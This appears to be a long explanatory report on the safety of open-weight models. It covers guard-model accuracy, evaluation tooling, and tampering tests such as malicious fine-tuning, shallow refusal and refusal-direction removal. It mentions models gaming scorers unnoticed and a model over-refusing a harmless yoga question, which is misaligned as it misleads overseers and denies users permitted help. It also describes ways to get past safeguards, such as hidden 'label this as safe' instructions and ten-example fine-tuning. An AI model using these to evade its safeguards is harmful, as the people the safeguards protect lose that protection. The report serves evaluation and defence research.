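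A guard model's score on known attacks is a poor guide to how well it will handle new ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 0.998 and 0.858 out of 1 on two published collections of jailbreaks in *PGuard* (2026). *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested the same guard on public prompts and 145 new ones, many of them posing as business or research requests. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that developers had trained their guards on the public prompts, though the new prompts may also be harder. Even with only 145 new prompts, the 57-point drop is far outside the margin of error.

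The other guards in Young's test failed in different ways. The Llama Guard models let through 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 scored just 6.5 points lower on the new prompts, but it and an NVIDIA guard sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them.

An attacker can also hide an instruction to the guard in a message, such as "label this as safe". OpenAI ran a related test in a chat setting, with user messages written to make the model say a phrase that its operator had forbidden. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from, and OpenAI doesn't know why it got worse.

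### One million prompts

Even a guard that does much better than these can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its guard catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

1,000 × 0.95 = 950 correct flags

999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false flags

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 9%. There are 999 harmless prompts for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless prompts produces far more false flags than correct ones.

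Published test results understate this problem because harmful examples make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. In *AdaGuard* (2026), GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of unsafe examples, and 69% of its flags were right. Those figures and its overall accuracy imply that half the examples were unsafe and that it wrongly flagged about 42% of the safe ones. At the same rates, only about 0.2% of its flags on the million prompts would be right. The real figure should be higher, because everyday prompts are probably easier to judge than the test's safe examples, but it is unlikely to reach 69%.

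Reviewing 10,940 flags at one minute each would take about 182 hours, or four and a half weeks for one full-time reviewer, which is a lot of work for a small team. The team could instead let the software block every flagged prompt without review. That would refuse 1% of harmless requests, which may be acceptable if users can rephrase them. Banning flagged users or reporting them to the police would not be acceptable, because about ten out of every eleven flags are wrong.

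Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the guard would miss more harmful prompts. To catch 95% of harmful prompts and be right in half its flags, the guard would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts.

The team could also copy OpenAI and have a slower reasoning guard recheck the flagged prompts. Suppose the second guard keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 63% of the remaining flags are correct, and the slower guard has to read only about 1% of the traffic. However, it would also clear 95 harmful prompts that the first guard had caught. The improvement would be smaller if both guards made the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on similar data.

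### From a company's policy to a tested system

A team also has to decide what to test. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, started a project called asago to help with this. Its partners include IBM Research, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Alan Turing Institute. Red Hat says that a company introducing an AI agent usually has to read its own policies, list the risks they mention, decide which ones apply, write tests, fix what fails and test again. Doing this by hand is slow and makes it hard for auditors to see what was checked.

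The asago software is meant to join these steps. For example, a bank's policy might forbid its chatbot from giving personal investment advice. A policy mapper would pick out that risk and match it to an entry in IBM's Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. Another component would turn it into a test scenario, such as a customer who keeps pressing for a share tip. Existing testing software would run the scenario. If the chatbot gave in, asago would recommend a fix, probably a guard at first, and the bank could install it and run the test again.

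Most of this is still a plan, but people can already try the policy mapping and a separate tool that checks whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Models handled exceptions badly in *SafePyramid*, so a bank would be wise to have someone compare the extracted risks with the original policy.

### Who uses the tools

Osprey has the best evidence of adoption. At Bluesky it processes over 45 million events a day, which lead to more than 100,000 enforcement actions, and Chang estimates it saves the safety team about $70,000 a year in data storage. Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* says the company runs the same version it gives away, so the free version is probably not cut down. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* also lists Matrix, an open messaging network, as a user.

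The messaging platform Kyodo says Coop, a newer tool, caught threats that had gone undetected. An unnamed adopter with tens of millions of users estimates that Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. Musubi sells a hosted service based on Coop for teams that can't run the software themselves.

Nearly all these figures come from ROOST or its partners. They measure activity and savings, but not whether users come to less harm or how many of Bluesky's 100,000 daily actions are mistakes. In November 2026 ROOST announced independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, which should help fill part of this gap. Khan noted soon after the launch that Meta, Reddit and Snap were missing from the project, which could limit its influence on common standards.

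### Does it matter that anyone can remove a guard?

Critics argue that guards do little to make open models safer, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the guard out. Supporters reply that most harm on platforms occurs where the operator wants protection. On a social network or a hosted chatbot, the guard runs on the operator's server, where a malicious user can't switch it off. ROOST designs its tools for this situation, and its roadmap limits the work to internal tools for organisations that host content.

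The reply is convincing for spam, harassment and the grooming of children, because the offender needs a platform to reach the victims. It also covers companies that build chatbots on open-weight models, but not someone who uses a model at home to write malware. It only partly covers CSAM, because an offender can generate it privately with no guard, and a platform's tools can help only once the offender tries to share it. Private misuse leaves few records, so it is hard to say how much of all harm passes through willing operators. Some operators are also unwilling to use these tools. For example, a companion app that makes money from long conversations may not want a guard that interrupts them.

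Publishing safety tools could also help people evade them. Bertucio responds in *Open by Design* that ROOST's code shows how a platform detects and routes content in general, but not which signals it looks for or how it decides. That is a fair answer for Osprey, because a spammer who reads the code still doesn't see Bluesky's rules, except for the T-shirt rule, which ROOST published in its case study.

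An attacker can download the same guard model a platform uses, try thousands of wordings in private and send only one that passes. The platform can make this harder by keeping secret the written policy the guard applies, or by using Osprey to combine the guard's verdict with an account's age and history, which the attacker can't test privately.

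## How can a model that anyone can modify be evaluated?

Most safety tests send a model a set of prompts and grade the replies. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because users get the same version that the testers had. An open-weight model can pass the same test, but a day later somebody may have fine-tuned it to refuse nothing. Some developers and researchers therefore modify a model before testing it, as an attacker would. Tests of modified and unmodified models can use much of the same software, which testers increasingly share.

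### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation needs a set of tasks, software that runs the model on them and a rule for scoring the results. In Inspect, a free framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024, these are the dataset, the solver and the scorer. Inspect's documentation includes a small test of security advice. One question is how to store passwords safely, and it comes with a reference answer. The solver sends the question to the model. Good replies can be worded in many ways, so the scorer is a language model that judges whether the reply agrees with the reference answer. By default the model under test grades itself, so a careful tester will choose a different grader.

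Tests of agents need more setup. In a hacking exercise called a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The solver gives the model a command line inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where its code can't damage anything, and lets it work for a fixed number of steps. The scorer only checks whether the answer contains the hidden text.

Inspect standardises how testers write and connect these parts. Testers can run the same test on a hosted model through an API or on downloaded weights on their own machine, usually by changing one setting. Inspect logs each run, so another team can read what the model did and check the score. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

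The framework's users include METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and several governments. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave up its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. The lab explains in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that converting its tests into partners' formats had been painful, and that it expected Inspect to supply features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes. It also expected to lose some control over the design and to wait longer for new features.

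Shared code can also spread mistakes. When Arcadia Impact, which maintains Inspect Evals, asked users for feedback in September 2025, staff at AISI and its US counterpart described tests that crashed, tools that were set up wrongly and models that gamed the scoring without anyone noticing. Some tests began to behave differently because software they relied on had changed. At the time, Arcadia Impact had money for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. It asked donors for $50,000 to keep going and received it. As with OpenSSL, though on a smaller scale, governments were relying on a project that hardly anyone paid for.

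### What prompts revealed about GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. A month later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

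To combine results from many tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method developed for human exams. It gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and estimates both from the results. The probability that the model succeeds is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above the task's difficulty would succeed about 91% of the time. This scale lets evaluators compare models that took different tests, but a single number hides any unusual strengths and weaknesses.

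CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the model's safeguards in three ways. It first made 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its replies less detailed.

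GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test of agents, and never refused over as many as 300 messages per task. Each task provides a version of V8 (the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) with a known flaw, and the agent has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

These results are compatible because the harmful purpose was explicit in the 30 requests, while the ExploitBench tasks looked like ordinary security research, which often involves building exploits. But an attacker can leave out the purpose. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't overtly malicious.

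In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how many relevant keywords its answer contained, but not whether the answer was correct, so a wrong answer could score well.

CAISI also gave the US models an advantage by testing them with their developers' external filters switched on. GLM-5.2 had no filters, because someone running it at home wouldn't have any. This is a fair comparison of what users encounter, but it doesn't show which developer was better at refusal training.

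### Why CAISI calls the results a lower bound

CAISI says its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. One reason is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Even if 30 jailbreaks fail, the next one may work, so the model may be able to give worse replies than any the testers find.

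This limit also applies to hosted models. The other reason is specific to open weights. An attacker can remove the refusals instead of looking for a jailbreak, and CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 modified in this way. Its refusal results help predict what careless users will get from the model, but they are of little use for predicting what determined attackers will get.

The ExploitBench result is more informative about attackers because the model refused nothing, so its score mostly reflects its ability. It earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An attacker would gain little on this test by disabling refusals, but might still raise the score with better software or further training.

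### How much prompt-only tests can miss

Che and colleagues compared testing with prompts to testing with tampering. They trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology, a process called unlearning. They applied eight unlearning methods, saved several versions from each, and added one version that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. They measured success with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

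The original model scored 70%, and it scored 26% after unlearning with the method that worked best overall. The best prompt attack raised that score to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Someone who had tested the model only with prompts would reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The pattern was similar for most of the other methods. In a comparison of the best version of each, tampering brought seven of the eight back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth stayed at 36%, but it often had trouble producing fluent text, so it would have been of little use.

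On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues also used private prompt attacks from AISI that most of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those on 60 models.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost all of the models came from eight training runs on the same small model, and larger models may behave differently. But the difference between 28% and 66% is still large enough to matter. The tampering attacks also needed less computation than the best prompt attacks.

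Che and colleagues think that tampering tests are useful for hosted models too. They compare this testing to designing buildings for loads well above those expected in use. A model that resists fine-tuning is likely to resist prompts that nobody has invented yet. When they tried to predict how vulnerable a model was to its worst prompt attack, adding the tampering results modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

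A tampering test measures what one team achieved with its own data, methods and budget. An attacker with more of any of these might do better, so the test doesn't give a true upper bound either.

### Measuring the safety gap

A developer can't learn much from a tampering test without some way of measuring the damage. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published free software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, and estimate it with a simple product:

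effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The safety gap is a metric's value after removing the safeguards minus its value before. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, the test series that includes WMDP-Bio. WMDP's questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them.

Suppose a model answers 85% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 4% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.85 × 0.04, or 0.034. If someone removes its safeguards and it complies with 95% of the requests, the value rises to 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.808. The safety gap is the difference between the two values, about 0.77, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

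Dombrowski and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and smaller Qwen models, with and without their safeguards. In biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. With their safeguards removed, they complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the safeguards had affected how often the models refused requests but not the knowledge they contained.

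Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. With the safeguards in place, nearly all the original models had an effective dangerous capability below 0.05, because larger models knew more but were also better at refusing, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Once the safeguards were removed, the larger models were clearly more dangerous. A developer that tests only the release version could therefore release increasingly dangerous models and get a similarly reassuring score for each.

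The toolkit also checks whether tampering makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of replies to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, but refusal removal had almost no effect. The multiple-choice scores did not reflect these losses, so a developer that used only those scores would misjudge how useful each modified model would be to an attacker.

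The exact values are less reliable than the pattern. A model that guessed on every WMDP question would still get about 25% right, so if it always complied, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. They would have preferred to use realistic harmful questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers.

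In July 2025, researchers found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. Since then, *TamperBench* (2026) has brought a larger set of attacks and defences into a shared test suite.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals reveals what it can already do. A well-funded attacker could go further and train the model to be better at causing harm. OpenAI tested for this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

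OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be much more dangerous than the open-weight models people could already download.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

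The team then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology version practised searching the web and answering specialist questions. It also learned to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, because the model had trailed experts most on this task in early experiments. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a web browser. The team blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating.

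The comparison models were OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below High capability, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Did fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the experts? | Compared with o3 |
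|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Yes | Worse |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | No | One point better |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | No | Worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | No | Worse |

The long-answer test shows why modifying the model first matters. The release version scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts on both protocol tests, in which it had to work out what had gone wrong in an experiment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

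Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but mostly by small margins. Its true lead was probably even smaller, because Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned the other open models or given them all the same tools. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what attackers could do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier.

That conclusion depended partly on timing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that these models had reached a level where gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. If every developer reasons this way, each release can look harmless next to the previous one while the overall danger keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also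 consider absolute risk.

### Why training barely improved its hacking

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. On professional-level challenges, its improvement was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 points below o3. OpenAI also tested models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to combine several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored zero on these unless it received hints.

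Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. In 74% of its attempts, the model didn't try to use the browser. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early, and it had already received a lot of training in general agent skills.

An attacker can also keep trying. The team estimated the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts with the formula

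*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where *p* is the chance of success in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, *α* would be 1. It is lower when a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so that extra attempts add less. From the results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could afford that when searching open-source code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

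### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model hadn't reached High capability in either field. The results contributed to the company's decision to release the weights, although Wallace and colleagues say their study alone doesn't establish the level of risk.

OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. According to METR (2025), one of the protocol tests had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added the training on faulty protocols after METR asked for more relevant practice material.

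METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see most of the scores but can't check how OpenAI drew its conclusion from them.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change. The test also left out some routes to harm. For example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the result, and someone else might then misuse it.

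This was still a much more demanding test than checking whether the release version refuses harmful requests. Few developers could repeat it at the same scale, because it used OpenAI's own training software and a lot of computing power. A small developer could use the Safety Gap Toolkit instead, but would learn only how much dangerous capability the model's safeguards were hiding, not how much more dangerous further training could make it.

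### Why the scores can mislead

Published test questions spread across the web and can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, which may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test. The table compares scores on a well-known public test with scores on PortBench, a test that CAISI keeps private.

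| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Leaked questions may explain some of the difference between these gaps, but the tests also require different skills. SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing reported bugs, while PortBench involves rewriting a program in another language.

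When a test of dangerous knowledge leaks, a model that has seen the answers will look more dangerous than it is. Leaks can also make a model look safer than it is, if it has learned to refuse the exact prompts in a public safety test. Young suspected that this had happened with guard models.

Testers can also underestimate the danger if they fail to get a model to perform at its best. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for mathematics tests, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also finds that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and the amount of text it lets a model process. Scores from two organisations may therefore not be comparable even when both use the same questions. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results before relying on its own.

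OpenAI's test had similar weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the documents on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI says its hacking scores are probably lower bounds for reasons like these.

Results also go out of date. By the time OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it had stopped reporting scores on high-school hacking challenges because the challenges had become too easy to be informative. The bigger problem for an open-weight model is that its weights stay available while the tools for using and modifying them improve. Someone who downloads gpt-oss today can give it better agent software than OpenAI had in 2025, or fine-tune it on examples written by a stronger model. These changes could reduce the weaknesses that held it back on hacking, such as poor time management.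 A developer can repeat the test with newer tools, but it can't take the model back if it proves more dangerous.

The most realistic tests are also the hardest to share. Dombrowski and colleagues published their harmful questions but not the answers. CAISI keeps its safeguard questions private, and OpenAI didn't release its maliciously fine-tuned models. Withholding this material protects the public and keeps the questions out of training data, but outsiders can't repeat the work or check it for mistakes.

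Shared software partly solves this problem. A government institute can write its own dangerous questions, keep them secret and run them with the same public code that everyone else uses. Other people can then check how the test works, but they still have to trust the institute about the questions.

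## How does fine-tuning remove safeguards, and how do defences try to stop it?

As the Safety Gap Toolkit tests showed, refusal training affects which requests a model answers far more than it affects what the model knows. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes this training as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model. An attacker therefore only has to fine-tune the model to stop refusing, without teaching it anything dangerous.

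Researchers have proposed dozens of defences. Some work only when a company runs the fine-tuning itself. Others change the weights before release, and most of these have held up worse in outside tests than their creators reported.

### A few examples are enough

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used small sets of harmful requests paired with full answers, and also ordinary datasets with no harmful purpose. They then gave each model 330 new harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got a 5, the most harmful grade, before and after fine-tuning.

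| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training on ten examples through OpenAI's API cost less than $0.20. Afterwards, the models had mostly stopped refusing requests. They had not memorised particular answers, because none of the 330 test requests appeared in the training data.

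The harmless datasets did less damage, but they matter more to ordinary developers, who have no reason to expect harmless data to weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. A model may forget some of its refusal training while it learns something else, and examples that reward helpfulness may make it less likely to refuse. Both models are old now, but newer ones have the same weakness. *TamperBench* found an effective attack on each of the 21 open-weight models in its main comparison.

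### The first words of a reply

Some of the same researchers then looked for the reason in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they made the pretrained version of the model, which had no refusal training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model that people who open with such an apology rarely go on to help.

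Refusal training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

*P*(whole reply) = *P*(first words) × *P*(rest of the reply, given the first words)

Suppose both factors start at 0.9. If training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the product falls to 0.0009. The model looks safe, but training has only made the opening of its response safer.

Real models come close to this. When Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions token by token, the predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. If a reply started as a harmful answer, the chat models continued it more than half the time. Their training data probably contained no examples of stopping partway, because people don't write training examples that start with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal.

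Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the first words of a reply most. A model with refusal training gives a very low probability to the opening of a helpful answer to a harmful request, so the error on those words is large and leads to a large adjustment. In one run on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

To teach Llama-2 to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, researchers trained it on 256 examples of replies that start out harmful and then break off into a refusal. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it 51.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the retrained model. The retrained model also lost less of its safety after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove its safeguards.

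Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow refusal as a known property of current models. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a version of it in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They studied small Llama and Qwen models trained to reason like DeepSeek R1. An internal signal linked to refusal was still present while these models read a harmful request, but it dropped sharply at the first token they wrote, usually something like "Okay" or "Alright". Making one of the models start instead with a single safety-related word cut its harmful replies from 37.4% to 4.5%.

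*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that protecting only the first few tokens of a reply isn't enough, because the reply can also go wrong later. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. Shallow refusal therefore seems to come from the usual way of training, and developers could reduce it by training models differently.

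### One internal direction

While a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a particular direction in that space often corresponds to a concept, such as a language or a mood.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights. Suppressing it stopped most refusals of harmful requests and left the models' other abilities nearly intact. When the researchers strengthened it instead, the models refused harmless requests as well. One of Google's Gemma models declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Refusal removal is based on this discovery. It needs no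 harmful examples or fine-tuning, so it is even cheaper than the attacks in the 2023 study.

A single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two of the revisions to that account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

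*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of dangerous requests and of requests that were too vague to answer. The directions for these sets differed, but strengthening any of them had almost the same effect of making the model refuse more of everything. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Arditi and colleagues' account is therefore incomplete as a theory of refusal, but accurate enough for an attacker who only wants to remove the safety refusals.

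*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested whether training can make refusal depend on more of the model, using three methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. Training on written reasons for each refusal changed how the models computed refusals and, in two of the three, spread the signal more evenly across their layers. Training the models to prefer refusals over harmful answers worked best against harmful prompts. One model trained that way complied with none of 420 such prompts, but it also refused 31.6% of harmless prompts that sounded risky, up from 0.4% before training. No method produced refusals that were both spread out and easy to correct without making the model less capable.

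### Defences that need control of the fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can, among other protections, screen the training data, but attackers can write data that looks innocent. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 flagged all 100 harmful examples, but neither it nor the other filters flagged ten examples that were written to make the model more obedient and contained nothing harmful.

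The company can also add refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful replies was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the refusals and 1.8% before any fine-tuning.

A third option is to change the training itself. Since the first words of a reply matter so much, Qi and colleagues designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much they can change. The further a token's probability moves from its original value, the less that token counts in training, and this limit is much tighter for the first five tokens than for the rest. With this method, 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Performance for legitimate customers fell only slightly on most tasks. On one test of summarising conversations, for example, the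 model scored 50.1 instead of 51.7.

In Security Vectors, the provider first trains a small add-on that makes the model harmful, then keeps it attached and frozen during the customer's fine-tuning. Because the add-on already supplies the harmful behaviour, fine-tuning puts little pressure on the model's own weights to produce it. The provider removes the add-on when fine-tuning ends.

None of these methods can protect downloaded weights, because attackers choose their own data and training software. *TamperBench* makes the same point about methods that repair a model after fine-tuning, since an attacker has no reason to run them.

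Developers who want to keep the safeguards can still add refusals to their own data or use the constrained method. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source training software could mix in refusals by default, which would protect developers who don't know about the problem.

### What a defence inside the weights has to do

If a developer will have no control over fine-tuning, it has to build the whole defence into the weights before release. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) aimed to make harmful fine-tuning require so much data or computing power that an attacker would do just as well to train a model from scratch.

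*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for a good defence. Attackers should need many more training steps to make the model harmful. The model should stay about as good at ordinary tasks. The protection should cover harmful examples that the developer didn't use, and honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. The last condition is easy to overlook, but without it a defence could succeed by blocking all fine-tuning, which would remove one of the main advantages of open weights.

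Most of these defences target the harmful loss *L*ₕ, which is the model's average error when it predicts harmful answers to harmful requests. A fine-tuning attack searches for weights that make *L*ₕ small. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences and found two broad strategies. One tries to keep *L*ₕ high during an attack. The other lets *L*ₕ fall but makes the model's other abilities collapse at the same time.

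### Limiting how far fine-tuning can shift a model

Fine-tuning on harmful examples shifts a model's activations, and after a large enough shift the model no longer refuses. Vaccine, which Tiansheng Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, prepares the model for such shifts. During refusal training, it disturbs the activations in whatever way does the most damage, and trains the model to give the right reply anyway. In symbols, it looks for weights *θ* that achieve

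min over *θ* of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ρ* of *L*(*θ*, *δ*) ]

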